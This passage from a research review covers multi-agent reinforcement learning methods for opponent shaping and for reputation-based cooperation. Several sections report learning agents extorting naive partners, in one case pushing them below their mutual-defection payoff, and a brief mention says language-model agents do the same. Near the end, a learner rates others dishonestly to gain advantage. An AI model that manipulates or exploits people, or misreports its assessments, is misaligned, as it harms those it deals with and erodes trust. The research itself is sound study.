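*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) replaces the one-step forecast with a method called M-FOS, which treats a series of games against a learning partner as one long game. The partner updates its strategy after each game, and the M-FOS agent tries to maximise its total reward over the series. Losing a little in an early game is worthwhile if the partner then learns to cooperate. The agent discovers this by trial and error, so it needs neither a formula for the partner's learning nor the second derivatives that LOLA uses.

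*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) simplified M-FOS into an algorithm called SHAPER. M-FOS uses one network to play each game and another to adjust its strategy between games. SHAPER does both with a single network that keeps its memory through the whole series of games. The memory records what has happened in the current game, which the agent needs in order to reciprocate, and how the partner has changed from game to game, which is evidence of how the partner learns.

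During a series, the partner keeps learning, while SHAPER's network stays the same and only its memory changes. After the series, a training procedure tries many slightly different versions of the network and adjusts it towards those that earned more. SHAPER then starts another series with a new partner and an empty memory.

An agent trained to shape how others learn picks up different behavior depending on its training partners. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS commonly learns to exploit naive learners when it trains against them, whereas two M-FOS agents trained to shape each other learn reciprocity.

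Neither approach is limited to two players in principle. Foerster and colleagues presented LOLA with two players to keep it simple, and noted that the same derivation works for any number. The added term then becomes a sum with one part for each partner. In practice, the agent has more situations to learn about when there are more players, as M-Qubed does.

Because influence is weaker in a large group, the added term shrinks. In the public goods example, it falls from 0.64η in a pair to about 0.026η in a group of ten, while the payoff a player gives up by reciprocating rises from 0.2*x* to 0.84*x*. Groups are difficult for SHAPER because its memory must separate the learning of several partners who are also reacting to one another. Khan and colleagues tested it only with one partner at a time.

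### A test with three to five players

In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) ran the first direct test in larger groups. They extended SHAPER to any number of players and compared it with LOLA and with groups of only naive learners. They tested four games with three, four and five players, in series of 1,000 games of 100 rounds each.

| Game | Effect of cooperating | Cooperators needed |
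|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Costs 1 and gives every other player 2 | No minimum |
| Snowdrift | Shares the cost of clearing a road that everyone uses | One |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Costs 3; everyone gets 5 if enough players cooperate | 2 of 3, 3 of 4 or 3 of 5 |
| Stag Hunt | Costs 3; each hunter adds 6 to a catch that everyone shares | At least half |

When a single learning-aware agent played with naive learners, SHAPER achieved higher total welfare than LOLA in most of the games. But the advantage over naive learning shrank as the number of players grew, and in the larger groups neither method reliably found better outcomes than naive learners. SHAPER exploited its partners in all the three-player games but had mixed success in games with more players. It had the most trouble in Stag Hunt and the Tragedy of the Commons.

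The decline in the prisoner's dilemma occurs even though adding players raises the benefit of full cooperation in this version. Full cooperation beats full defection by 3 per player in a group of three and by 7 in a group of five. One possible reason for the decline is that SHAPER must respond to all the other players with a single action. If it cooperated in proportion to the number of others who had cooperated, a naive learner's cooperation would bring a return of 1 in a group of three, just enough to offset what the learner gives up by cooperating, and only 0.5 in a group of five.

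The Tragedy of the Commons is unusual because the five-player version is easier than the four-player one. Souly and colleagues' explanation is that agents searching at random find a successful outcome more often with five players. They put the chance at 50% for five players and 31% for four, based on counting outcomes when each player is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

| Players | Cooperators needed | Successful outcomes | Chance of success | Chance that one player's choice decides |
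|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 + 1 = 4 of 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 1 = 5 of 16 | 31% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 3 | 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 of 32 | 50% | 37.5% |

With five players, for example, there are 10 ways to have exactly three cooperators, 5 ways to have four and 1 way to have five.

The last column shows why naive learners tend to abandon cooperation anyway. A player gains 5 by cooperating only when it makes the difference between the group's failure and success. If the others choose at random, the expected gain is 2.5 in the three-player game and about 1.9 in the other two, less than the 3 a cooperator gives up. A group of five succeeds by chance more often than a group of four, but its members have no more reason to keep cooperating.

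Souly and colleagues then increased the number of SHAPER agents in each group, and the results again differed by game. In Snowdrift, welfare rose because only one player has to clear the road and the SHAPER agents became better at leaving that work to a particular naive learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, welfare was highest when about a third of the group used SHAPER. It fell when SHAPER agents were the majority, because they exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. The one-third figure is approximate, since the closest possible shares in a group of five are one-fifth and two-fifths.

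In the two games that need many cooperators, adding SHAPER agents did not generally help. Two SHAPER agents coordinated in the three-player game, with one cooperating and the other defecting, but coordination failed with more players or more SHAPER agents. It failed even though the agents had familiar partners. Souly and colleagues trained each set of SHAPER agents together, kept the most successful sets and never mixed agents from different sets. Coordination would be harder in most real groups.

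### Larger groups since 2023

A later method has produced cooperation in a larger group. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced opponent shaping to a simple adjustment of ordinary reinforcement learning. An action's advantage is how much better it is for a player than what that player could expect on average. At time *t*, the method replaces the agent's own advantage, *A*₁(*t*), with

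*A*₁(*t*) + βγ × (discounted sum of the agent's past advantages) × *A*₂(*t*),

where *A*₂(*t*) is the partner's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the adjustment. If the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, it becomes more likely to take actions that benefit its partner. If it has gone badly, it becomes more likely to take actions that harm its partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way played much like tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's added term has a similar form.

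They derived the method for two players but also used it in Commons Harvest, a game where seven agents gather from a shared resource that they can exhaust. In one test, five copies of their agent played with two agents that exploited the resource, and they report better results than with earlier methods. This is the strongest evidence so far that shaping can work with more than a few players. But five of the seven players were copies, and all the strategies were fixed during the test. The test therefore shows that training with shaping can produce strategies suited to a group, but not whether such agents can influence unfamiliar learners.

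*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for any number of players, summing the adjustment over all the agent's partners. The sum of the agent's own past advantages is the same for every partner, so after a bad period the agent becomes less likely to take actions that benefit any of them, regardless of who caused its losses. The method scales well because it does not track individuals, but this also means it cannot single out a defector for punishment.

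### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Mixing different kinds of learner can help cooperation for a reason largely unrelated to group size. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found that learning-aware agents cooperated with one another if they also trained with naive learners. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect.

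Against naive learners, the learning-aware agents discovered strategies close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategies, which ensure that the extortionist's gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of its partner's. In this game, an agent can gain three times as much as its partner by cooperating with probability 5/7 after the partner cooperates and never cooperating after the partner defects.

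If the partner always cooperates, it earns 3/7, or about 0.43 per round, and the extortionist earns 9/7, or about 1.29. If the partner always defects, both earn 0. A naive learner therefore gains by cooperating more, even though the extortionist gets most of the benefit. Learning-aware agents found such strategies even when they began by always defecting.

Two fixed extortionists would end up in permanent mutual defection, because each sometimes defects and neither forgives. But each gives the other a reason to cooperate, since extra cooperation lowers a player's payoff by 1 and brings back 5/7 × 2, or about 1.43. When both are still learning, they become more cooperative, and the extortion fades. Meulemans and colleagues observed this when they trained agents against naive learners and then let those agents play each other.

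A pool of both naive and learning-aware partners combines the two stages. Naive partners reward a learning-aware agent for reciprocating, which makes unconditional defection unattractive. Learning-aware partners resist extortion and reward the agent for cooperating more. In 32 runs with exactly calculated slopes, Meulemans and colleagues found that agents in the mixed pool learned to cooperate.

When the pool contained only learning-aware agents, they kept defecting against each other. No agent could observe a partner learning during a series of games, so none discovered that its own behaviour could make a partner more cooperative.

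This also explains why two LOLA agents cooperate without any naive learners present. Each models its partner as a naive learner, starting from the partner's actual strategy. If it looks only a few steps ahead, the modeled partner stays close to the real one, and the agent gets both kinds of pressure. With 20 steps, the modeled partner moved too far from the real one, and the two agents tried to extort each other and earned little.

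Meulemans and colleagues repeated the mixed-pool experiment with neural networks and their own training rule, COALA-PG. Three-quarters of the partners were naive learners, and the rest were separately trained learning-aware agents. No agent knew in advance which kind it faced. The learning-aware agents extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other. When the same networks trained with the M-FOS rule instead, the whole group defected.

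The difference comes from each naive learner updating on 16 games at once, so one action by its partner has only a small effect on what it learns. The M-FOS rule gives too much weight to the rewards of the current game, so agents that use it miss this effect. A mixed pool is therefore not enough if the agents cannot detect their influence on the naive learners.

The neural-network result is in some doubt. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, rebuilt COALA-PG from its description because no code was available. Their version learned to shape naive learners at least as fast as the original, but they could not reproduce the original's training in a mixed pool. This suggests that the neural-network version depends on details that are hard to recover, but it does not affect the result from exact slopes.

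### Cooperation without a model of learning

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), suggests that agents may not need a special method for anticipating how others learn. The researchers trained networks that choose each move based on the full history of the current game. Each learner played half of its 100-round games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy, without being told which kind of partner it had. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

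The experiments used two training algorithms, each with 10 random seeds. One is A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that treats the partner as part of the environment. The other learns to predict how a game will continue and simulates the next 15 rounds before choosing a move. The learners came to cooperate with each other under both algorithms.

On average, the random strategies cooperate as often after a partner defects as after it cooperates, so they offer no general reward for cooperating. They do reward adaptation, because a learner that faces a new strategy in every game does best by working out how its partner behaves and adjusting before the game ends. Within a game, it then resembles a naive learner, because it responds to whatever its partner currently rewards.

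Other learners can exploit an adaptive agent. When Weis and colleagues froze one and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. When two of these extorting agents played each other, each led the other to cooperate more during the game, and training then reinforced the change. With A2C, some pairs later returned to mutual defection, so cooperation at this stage was less stable than the final results from the mixed pool suggest.

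To test the explanation, Weis and colleagues removed the random strategies, and the learners ended in mutual defection. The same happened when they kept the random strategies but told each learner at the start whom it was facing. A learner that already knows its partner's strategy doesn't need to adapt during play, so other learners can't use that adaptation to influence it.

The second test is more informative because it keeps the same mixture of partners and removes only the need to infer who they are. Variety therefore cannot be the whole cause. The first test also removed the games between random strategies that the predictive learners had studied before training, so it is harder to say why they failed. The A2C learners had no such preparation, and they failed too.

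Both studies trace cooperation to partners that respond to how others treat them. In Meulemans and colleagues' pool, these partners are naive learners, which update between games. In Weis and colleagues' pool, the learners themselves adapt within a game, and the fixed strategies only give them a reason to be adaptable. The second result is easier to apply because it doesn't require naive learners or built-in assumptions about how they learn.

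Every game in both pools had two players, so the results concern partners of different kinds and partners that change from game to game. They do not show that the same pressures would work in a group game, where an extortionist cannot single out one partner.

Souly and colleagues found that a prisoner's dilemma group did best when about a third of its members were shaping. A larger share of SHAPER agents lowered welfare because they exploited the few naive learners left, so the reason differs from that in the other cases where variety helped. No study has yet trained agents in a varied pool like those Meulemans or Weis and colleagues used and then tested them in group games of increasing size.

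### Learning-aware agents that meet other methods

Training with a mixed pool also prepares an agent only for partners somewhat like those in the pool. Lee and colleagues introduced DUOS, a method in which a network learns how an agent should update its strategy after each game, using only that agent's own experience. In the main training stage, 40% of the agent's partners were copies of itself, 40% were naive learners, and the rest were agents that almost always cooperate or almost always defect.

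In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, DUOS agents cooperated with each other in 93% of rounds over a series of 50 games, and in nearly all rounds by the end. Agents from separate training runs did the same, so the cooperation was not just a convention learned with one partner.

Lee and colleagues held a tournament among DUOS, seven other shaping methods or variants, and a naive learner. The eight shaping methods averaged about 1.67 per round against one another, roughly a third of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. DUOS and LOLA did well together, earning 2.58 and 2.76, but M-FOS and SHAPER earned only 1.42 and 1.35, though both are built to influence a learning partner. Many of these agents had trained only against naive learners, so each probably tried to exploit a partner that would not give in.

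Crandall and Goodrich found the same pattern with M-Qubed, which did well when paired with a copy of itself and much worse with most other algorithms. Learning awareness has not removed that gap. It has improved results with one class of partner, naive learners, and often only one of the two players benefits.

### Is the resulting cooperation fair to naive learners?

The same naive learner played every method in the tournament, so the methods' results can be compared directly. The table shows average payoffs per round over the whole series, including the early games. The COALA-PG entry is Lee and colleagues' own version, trained only against naive learners.

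| Method | Its payoff | Naive learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| COALA-PG | 2.02 | 1.93 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 |

LOLA and the naive learner shared the gains almost equally, and both did far better than under mutual defection. With DUOS, the naive learner earned less than its minimax value of 1. By the end of the series, the naive learner cooperated in 93% of rounds and DUOS in only 16%. DUOS can keep its partner below the mutual-defection payoff because it keeps changing its strategy while the naive learner follows. A fixed extortion strategy cannot do this to a partner that learns its best response. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a similar result between language models.

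Some naive learners benefit from a learning-aware partner. In Khan and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, played by moving around a grid, two naive learners earned 5.6 each per game. A naive learner paired with SHAPER earned 21.5, nearly as much as SHAPER's 22.4. In the Coin Game, by contrast, SHAPER earned 4.6 and its naive partner lost 3.4. In Meulemans and colleagues' game about cleaning a shared river, naive learners also earned more with COALA-PG agents than with agents trained by other methods, although the naive learners did more of the cleaning.

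Whether extortion is acceptable therefore depends partly on what it is compared with. A naive learner that gets 0.43 from extortion is better off than under mutual defection, where it would get 0, and both players would do worse if it refused. But mutual defection is a weak standard, because the extortionist could have offered equal cooperation, which would have given the naive learner 1.

It also matters whether the naive learners stay in the population or serve only for training. Meulemans and colleagues discarded theirs after training, and Weis and colleagues used fixed strategies, whose payoffs didn't matter beyond the experiment. If the trained agents then met only each other, they would cooperate on fairly equal terms. But the agents in Meulemans and colleagues' pool went on extorting naive partners after learning to cooperate with one another, so in a lasting mixed population the naive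 learners would keep getting worse terms.

A naive learner could do better by becoming learning-aware itself. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, a naive learner earned −1.54 with a LOLA partner, while a LOLA agent in its place earned −1.04, and the partner also earned more. But if every naive learner did this, the pool would lose the mix of naive and learning-aware agents that made cooperation possible in Meulemans and colleagues' experiments. That may be a problem mainly for agents that start learning after the naive learners are gone. In those experiments, agents that had already learned to extort naive partners went on to cooperate when they played only each other, while agents that started out in a purely learning-aware pool never stopped defecting.

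## Can reputation hold many learners to cooperation?

When a learner meets a stranger for only one round, that partner can't reward or punish it later. The learner might still cooperate if its conduct affected how the next partner treated it. Crandall and Goodrich proposed reputation in roughly this sense as a remedy for M-Qubed, but the word can also describe how two agents assess each other.

*Establishing Reputation Using Social Commitment in Repeated Games* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2004) defines a reputational equilibrium as one in which no agent believes it would gain by changing its own reputation. In its example, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each agent 3 and mutual defection pays each 2, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets 1. If each agent expects the other always to defect, neither has reason to change, because a cooperative move would lower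 its payoff to 1. If each plays tit-for-tat and expects the other to do the same, neither gains by defecting. Both are reputational equilibria, but the second pays more. The paper's algorithm, SPaM, aims for the higher-paying kind.

In this sense, an agent's reputation exists only in its current partner's memory and disappears when the pair separates. Such a reputation can sustain cooperation in the long encounters of McAvoy and colleagues' populations, but not between strangers who meet once. For reputation to work between strangers, information about an agent's past conduct has to reach its future partners. Cooperation that depends on this information is called indirect reciprocity.

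### Punishment without records

Even if nobody keeps records, a defection can eventually lead other players to defect against the defector. Michihiro Kandori (1992) and Glenn Ellison (1994) showed that this threat can sustain cooperation among players who cannot recognise one another. In their contagion strategies, everyone starts by cooperating, and any player who has seen a defection defects from then on. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, describes these strategies as a version of grim for randomly matched strangers.

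Suppose eight players form new random pairs every round, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and one of them starts to defect. The averages in the table come from counting the possible pairings.

| Round | Players defecting, on average | First defector's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.43 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 7.9 | 1.08 |

The first defector would have earned 3 every round by cooperating. It earns more than that for three rounds, but by the end of the sixth its total is lower than if it had cooperated. Punishment takes only a little longer to arrive in a larger population, because the number of defectors can double each round, so the number could reach about a thousand after 10 doublings and a million after 20. The patience players need therefore grows slowly with population size.

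Under contagion, everyone is punished for one player's defection, even if that defection was a mistake. A player that has just met a defector may also prefer to keep cooperating for a while to slow the spread. Ellison dealt with both problems by making the punishment milder, for example by having everyone return to cooperation at random times that all players can observe. Cooperation then survives mistakes, but only if they are rare enough for the size of the population.

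Players who never cooperate do more damage. Wolitzky, drawing on joint work with Takuo Sugaya, considers a population in which each player has a small, independent chance of being committed to defection. With 1,000 players and a 1% chance, the probability of exactly 10 committed defectors is 12.6%, and of exactly 11 is 11.4%. If there are 10 and one rational player also defects, the population looks as it would with 11. Chance produces 11 almost as often as 10, so the others can hardly base a punishment on the difference. A rational player's decision to defect therefore has little effect on how others treat that player, and every rational player gains by defecting. In a large enough population, the average payoff is close to that of mutual defection, however patient the players are.

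Recognising partners is enough only if the same pairs meet often, because each pair can then play grim separately. If the same pairs seldom meet, each player learns only whether its current partner cooperated, so it needs about as many rounds as there are players to keep track of them all. By then, punishment comes too late to matter. Cooperation becomes possible again if partners can tell each other what they know about everyone else. Wolitzky concludes that large communities need sanctions aimed at particular individuals and far more information than contagion strategies use.

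These theorems concern players who already know one another's strategies, so applying them to learners is an inference. A Q-learner that picks one of two actions at random in 10% of rounds defects by accident in 5% of all rounds. A hundred such learners would produce about five accidental defections per round, and contagion would start at once. Random exploration is less harmful than a permanent commitment to defect, because a learner can reduce it over time. But a learner that has not yet discovered cooperation behaves like a committed defector until it does. Contagion also makes it hard for a learner to discover that defecting lowers its later payoffs. In the example with eight players, the defector would have to connect its low payoffs from the fourth round onwards with its choice in the first, after being rewarded for defecting in the meantime.

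### When a good reputation is worth its cost

A record of players' actions can make the consequence of defecting come sooner and fall more directly on the defector. Suppose each player carries a label, good or bad, that depends on its last action. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by *c* and raises its partner's by *b*. Players cooperate unless they know that their partner is bad, and *q* is the chance that a player knows its partner's label.

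A player that defects saves *c* now. In the next round, its partner withholds *b* with probability *q*, so the expected loss is *qb*. Cooperating pays if *qb* is greater than *c*, or

*q* > *c*/*b*.

If *b* is 5 and *c* is 1, a player gains by cooperating when more than one partner in five knows its reputation. The condition is the same if the player would otherwise defect forever, because each defection saves *c* and loses *qb* one round later. If the player values the next round at only a fraction γ of the current one, the condition becomes γ*q* > *c*/*b*.

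Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived this condition for Q-learners. Cooperating with good partners and defecting against bad ones is a stable outcome of learning if and only if the condition holds. They simulated 100 learners with *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and *q* = 0.9. The learners began with higher estimates for defecting. Across 100 runs, they typically moved from always defecting to cooperating with good partners.

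The pessimistic start makes this a better test of reputation, because Geng and colleagues also found that two Q-learners with high starting estimates can stay close to full cooperation in a game with no reputation, provided they explore little. Defecting would still give them a higher reward, but they explore too rarely to correct their estimates.

However, Geng and colleagues programmed the simulated agents to always defect against bad partners, so the agents only had to learn how to treat good ones. The labels followed a rule called image scoring, which labels a player good if it cooperates and bad if it defects, whoever its partner is. An agent that cooperates therefore gives up *c* and gains a good label worth γ*qb*, even when its partner is bad. Whenever cooperating with a good partner is worthwhile, cooperating with a bad one is equally worthwhile. Agents that were free to choose would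 stop defecting against bad partners, and a good label would then be worth nothing.

### Why a record should show the reason for a defection

Image scoring treats a player that punishes a defector just like one that exploits a cooperator. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) call a record first-order if it depends only on the player's own actions. With such a record, any penalty for defecting against a cooperator applies equally to defecting against a defector.

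In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains a player 2 if its partner cooperates and 1 if its partner defects. No single value of a good record can make a player both cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, because the first requires a value of at least 2 and the second a value of no more than 1. Wolitzky reports that in games of this kind, first-order records allow only one strict equilibrium, meaning one where every player would lose by changing its strategy, and in it everyone always defects. Crandall and Goodrich tested M-Qubed on this game, which is among those where a simple list of past actions is least likely to help.

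The obstacle disappears in some games where defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, found that the same distinction matters without any central record. In their model, players see a few randomly chosen past actions of each partner, and a small fraction of the population follows fixed strategies. Only universal defection survives when defecting gains more against a cooperator, but cooperation can last when it gains more against a defector, provided players see at least two actions. In that case, players cooperate if they see no defections, defect if they see two or more, and sometimes defect if they see one.

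Letting a player's record also depend on what its partners did is enough to remove the restriction. Clark and colleagues call such records second-order. In a simple example from Wolitzky, a player's record is good if all its past encounters ended in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Two players with good records cooperate, and any other pair defects. A player can now punish a partner with a bad record and keep its own good record, because both players defect.

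In this version, one accidental defection between two good players permanently gives both of them bad records. If each player makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, half the population would lose its good standing after about 35 rounds. Clark and colleagues therefore allow players with bad records to return to good standing eventually. They prove that second-order records can then support almost full cooperation, if players live long and errors are rare.

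In research on indirect reciprocity, a player's new label usually depends on its partner's current label as well as its own action. Researchers call a rule for assigning these labels a social norm. The table gives the label a player receives under four well-known norms.

| Norm | Cooperates with good | Defects against good | Cooperates with bad | Defects against bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
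| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Simple standing and stern judging both excuse a player for defecting against a bad partner. They belong to a family of eight norms that can keep cooperation stable in evolutionary models. Geng and colleagues found that all eight can also keep cooperation stable among learners if partners can almost always see each other's labels and γ > *c*/*b*.

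### Learners under a fixed norm

The *c*/*b* condition determines when learners that already cooperate have a reason to continue, but it does not guarantee that they will start. Under any of these norms, a player surrounded by defectors still does best to defect, so the learners face something like Stag Hunt, with one good and one bad equilibrium.

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, studied which one learners reach. They had 10 Q-learners play the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, for 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters each. A central observer used stern judging to assign public labels, with an error in one label per thousand. The learners valued future payoffs highly, with a discount factor of 0.99, so the condition for stable cooperation was easily met.

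The learners still mostly defected. When the benefit of cooperating was five times the cost, they cooperated barely more than under a norm that labels everyone bad, whereas evolutionary models predict about 70% cooperation. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, cooperation reached only about 40%.

Anastassacos and colleagues then tried two ways to help the learners cooperate. One was to replace some learners with fixed reciprocators, which always cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. The other was to use introspective rewards, where a learner's reward is its actual payoff plus what its strategy would earn against a copy of itself. The table gives the results when the benefit of cooperation is five times its cost.

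| Who assigns the labels | Help | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Central observer | None | Little |
| Central observer | 20% fixed reciprocators | Reliably high |
| Central observer | Introspective rewards | Up to 75% |
| Central observer | 5% fixed reciprocators and introspective rewards | At least 90% |
| The agents themselves | None | Little |
| The agents themselves | 50% fixed reciprocators | 30% |
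| The agents themselves | 50% fixed reciprocators and introspective rewards | 80% |

The jump at 20% fits the *c*/*b* condition well. At first, the learners ignore labels, so a good label matters only when the next partner is a fixed reciprocator. With one reciprocator among ten agents, a learner meets it in one encounter in nine, and a good label is worth 5/9, less than the cost of 1. With two reciprocators, it is worth 10/9, slightly more than the cost. Anastassacos and colleagues found that the required proportion stayed the same in populations of other sizes, as this calculation predicts.

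The same reasoning may explain why Geng and colleagues' learners needed no fixed reciprocators. Those learners explored completely at random at first, except that they were programmed never to cooperate with a partner they knew to be bad. A player with a good label therefore received cooperation about half the time, while one with a recognised bad label received none. From the first round, this difference was worth about 0.9 × 5 × 0.5 = 2.25, more than twice what a player gave up by cooperating.

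Introspective rewards give each learner in a population some of the benefit of self-play by encouraging it to cooperate, but they do not determine which label marks the players to help. Under stern judging, a population could also cooperate by helping only players labelled bad, as long as everyone did so. With introspective rewards alone, some learners adopted this reversed rule while others helped only players labelled good, which limited cooperation between the two groups. Adding fixed reciprocators leads learners to the same rule, because the reciprocators help only players with one of the labels.

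Learners did better under a fixed norm in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024). Smit and Santos ran 50 simulations, each with 250,000 interactions among 50 Q-learners divided into groups of 45 and 5. In each interaction, one agent chose whether to help another, and its choice could depend on the other's reputation and group. When the recipient gained ten times what the helper gave up, stern judging produced nearly as much cooperation as it theoretically could, even though 1% of actions and judgements were wrong. Some other norms that were stable in theory produced much less cooperation. When the recipient gained less, the outcome depended heavily on how many learners began with estimates that favoured helping partners with good reputations.

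The way these agents learned may have helped. Whenever an agent received help, it credited the benefit to the last action it had taken as a donor. This rule built in the connection that cooperating with one partner can bring help from another, which Anastassacos and colleagues' learners had to discover. The two studies also used different versions of the game, so the learning rule is probably not the only reason for the difference.

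Smit and Santos also measured fairness by comparing the two groups' average payoffs. Some norms that set different standards for dealings within and between groups can sustain a population in which the majority cooperates only with its own members and the minority always defects. The majority can sustain cooperation among its own members when the minority always defects, but the minority cannot do so when the majority always defects. A population can therefore have a high overall rate of cooperation while a small group receives almost none.

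### Learning from what strangers do later

Reputation is hard to learn from because its rewards arrive indirectly. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) calls this the influence attribution problem. When a learner helps someone, the recipient rates the learner, later partners respond to that rating, and their responses change the partners' own ratings. Standard algorithms learn only from the eventual payoff, which is mixed with the effects of everything else that has happened since.

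In their method, the learner uses only public observations to model how each other agent acts and assigns ratings. It then calculates how a small change in its own behaviour would affect its later payoffs through the whole chain of ratings and actions. LOLA uses a similar calculation to anticipate how a partner will learn, but in this method the other agents' strategies are fixed and only their reputations change.

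In one test, a single learner played with a conditional cooperator and an agent that always defects. The learner earned 99% of the payoff expected under full cooperation, while the standard algorithms ended up almost never cooperating, whoever their partner was. When no pair could meet in the same roles more than once, so that reputation was the only way to influence others, the learner's share fell to 79%. In populations of 5 to 30 agents, with opponents that followed stern judging, it scored 93% to 95%.

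These results show that one learner can fit into a community that already has a working reputation system. Because no other agent was learning, they don't show that a community of such learners could create that system. Anastassacos and colleagues studied a harder problem, in which the value of a good label changes as the other learners change.

### When the agents judge one another

A central observer gives everyone the same information. If agents form their own opinions, they may disagree, and under most norms one disagreement leads to others. Suppose an observer mistakenly thinks a cooperative player is bad and defects against it. Anyone who thinks the player is good will then regard the observer as bad. If each observer misperceives 5% of actions, two observers will disagree about the same cooperative act 9.5% of the time, before the disagreement spreads.

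Krellner and Han (2025), in *Words are not Wind*, propose to limit this with public commitments. Two players who trust each other announce that they will cooperate, and observers then think well of a player who keeps the commitment and badly of one who breaks it. Without a commitment, the players defect and nobody judges them. An observer therefore doesn't need an opinion of the partner to judge whether a defection was justified. In an evolutionary model with 100 individuals, this produced stable cooperation even though each observer judged privately and sometimes made mistakes. However, the model assumes that everyone knows without error which pairs have made a commitment, and its players copy successful strategies instead of learning from their own payoffs.

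Reinforcement learners have so far needed some help to agree on how to judge one another. In Anastassacos and colleagues' decentralised experiment, a randomly chosen agent judged each encounter and got no reward for it. The agents learned a useful norm only with both fixed reciprocators and introspective rewards. In about 75% of cases they arrived at image scoring, the simplest norm in the table. Image scoring discourages punishment, but this weakness may matter less when half the population is programmed to punish.

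Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, changed the rewards instead. Their method, LR2, places agents on a grid where each plays with the same four neighbours and learns both how to act and how to rate them. In training, an agent's reward is

payoff × (β + (1 − β) × reputation),

where reputation runs from 0 to 1. If β is 0.5, an agent with the worst reputation keeps only half of its payoff for the purposes of learning. Ren and colleagues report more cooperation and clusters of cooperating agents. But the formula makes a good reputation valuable whether or not any partner responds to it, which is exactly what unaided learners have to discover. The agents also keep the same neighbours, so ordinary reciprocity could contribute.

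COOPER, a method introduced by Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, comes closer to unaided learning because it leaves the payoffs unchanged and gives the agents no norm. Ten agents play in random pairs for 50 steps per episode, share their opinions with neighbours on a social network, and revise their opinion of a partner after seeing its last two actions. Song and colleagues report that when all the agents used COOPER, shared norms and cooperation emerged together on several kinds of network.

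COOPER still has one built-in aid to agreement. Each agent is trained to seek higher payoffs, but is also penalised for opinions that differ from the average of its neighbours' opinions. The penalty reduces the disagreement that undermines private judgement, without specifying what the agents should approve of. All ten agents also learned in the same way, so the result comes from a form of self-play, though in a population larger than a pair. Song and colleagues separately tested COOPER with other co-players, and report that it can adapt to populations that already have a norm.

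Agents that learn to rate others may also learn to rate them dishonestly. In Lin and colleagues' test, the conditional cooperator was more generous when its own reputation was high, so the learner could gain by rating it well. When pairs could no longer meet again in the same roles, the learner gave everyone the same rating regardless of what they had done, so later partners could learn nothing from it.

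People can also have an incentive not to report bad behavior. Wolitzky describes a study of eBay in 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. Sellers often rated a buyer just after the buyer had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative, which suggests retaliation. A buyer who expected retaliation had a reason not to report a bad seller. In 2008 eBay changed its system so that only sellers received ratings.

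### Choosing partners and changing names

In all of these experiments with labels, agents had random partners or permanent neighbours, so they could act on a bad reputation only by defecting or cooperating less. In many real markets, people refuse to deal with someone they distrust.

Refusing to play has an advantage over defecting as a punishment. Clark and colleagues' analysis implies that first-order records can support cooperation if players can punish in a way that would not benefit them against a cooperative partner. Wolitzky's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which either player can refuse to play, which gives both a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Nobody gains by refusing a partner that is about to cooperate, so the record can penalise every defection and excuse every refusal without showing who the partner was.

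Without records, the freedom to leave can make cooperation harder, because a player could defect against one partner, leave, and do the same to the next. Wolitzky describes a solution in which new partners defect for a few rounds before they begin to cooperate. A player that betrays its partner then has to go through these rounds again with someone new. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 95% chance of surviving to the next round, two rounds of defection are enough. They reduce the average payoff moderately, to about 2.8 per round instead of 3.

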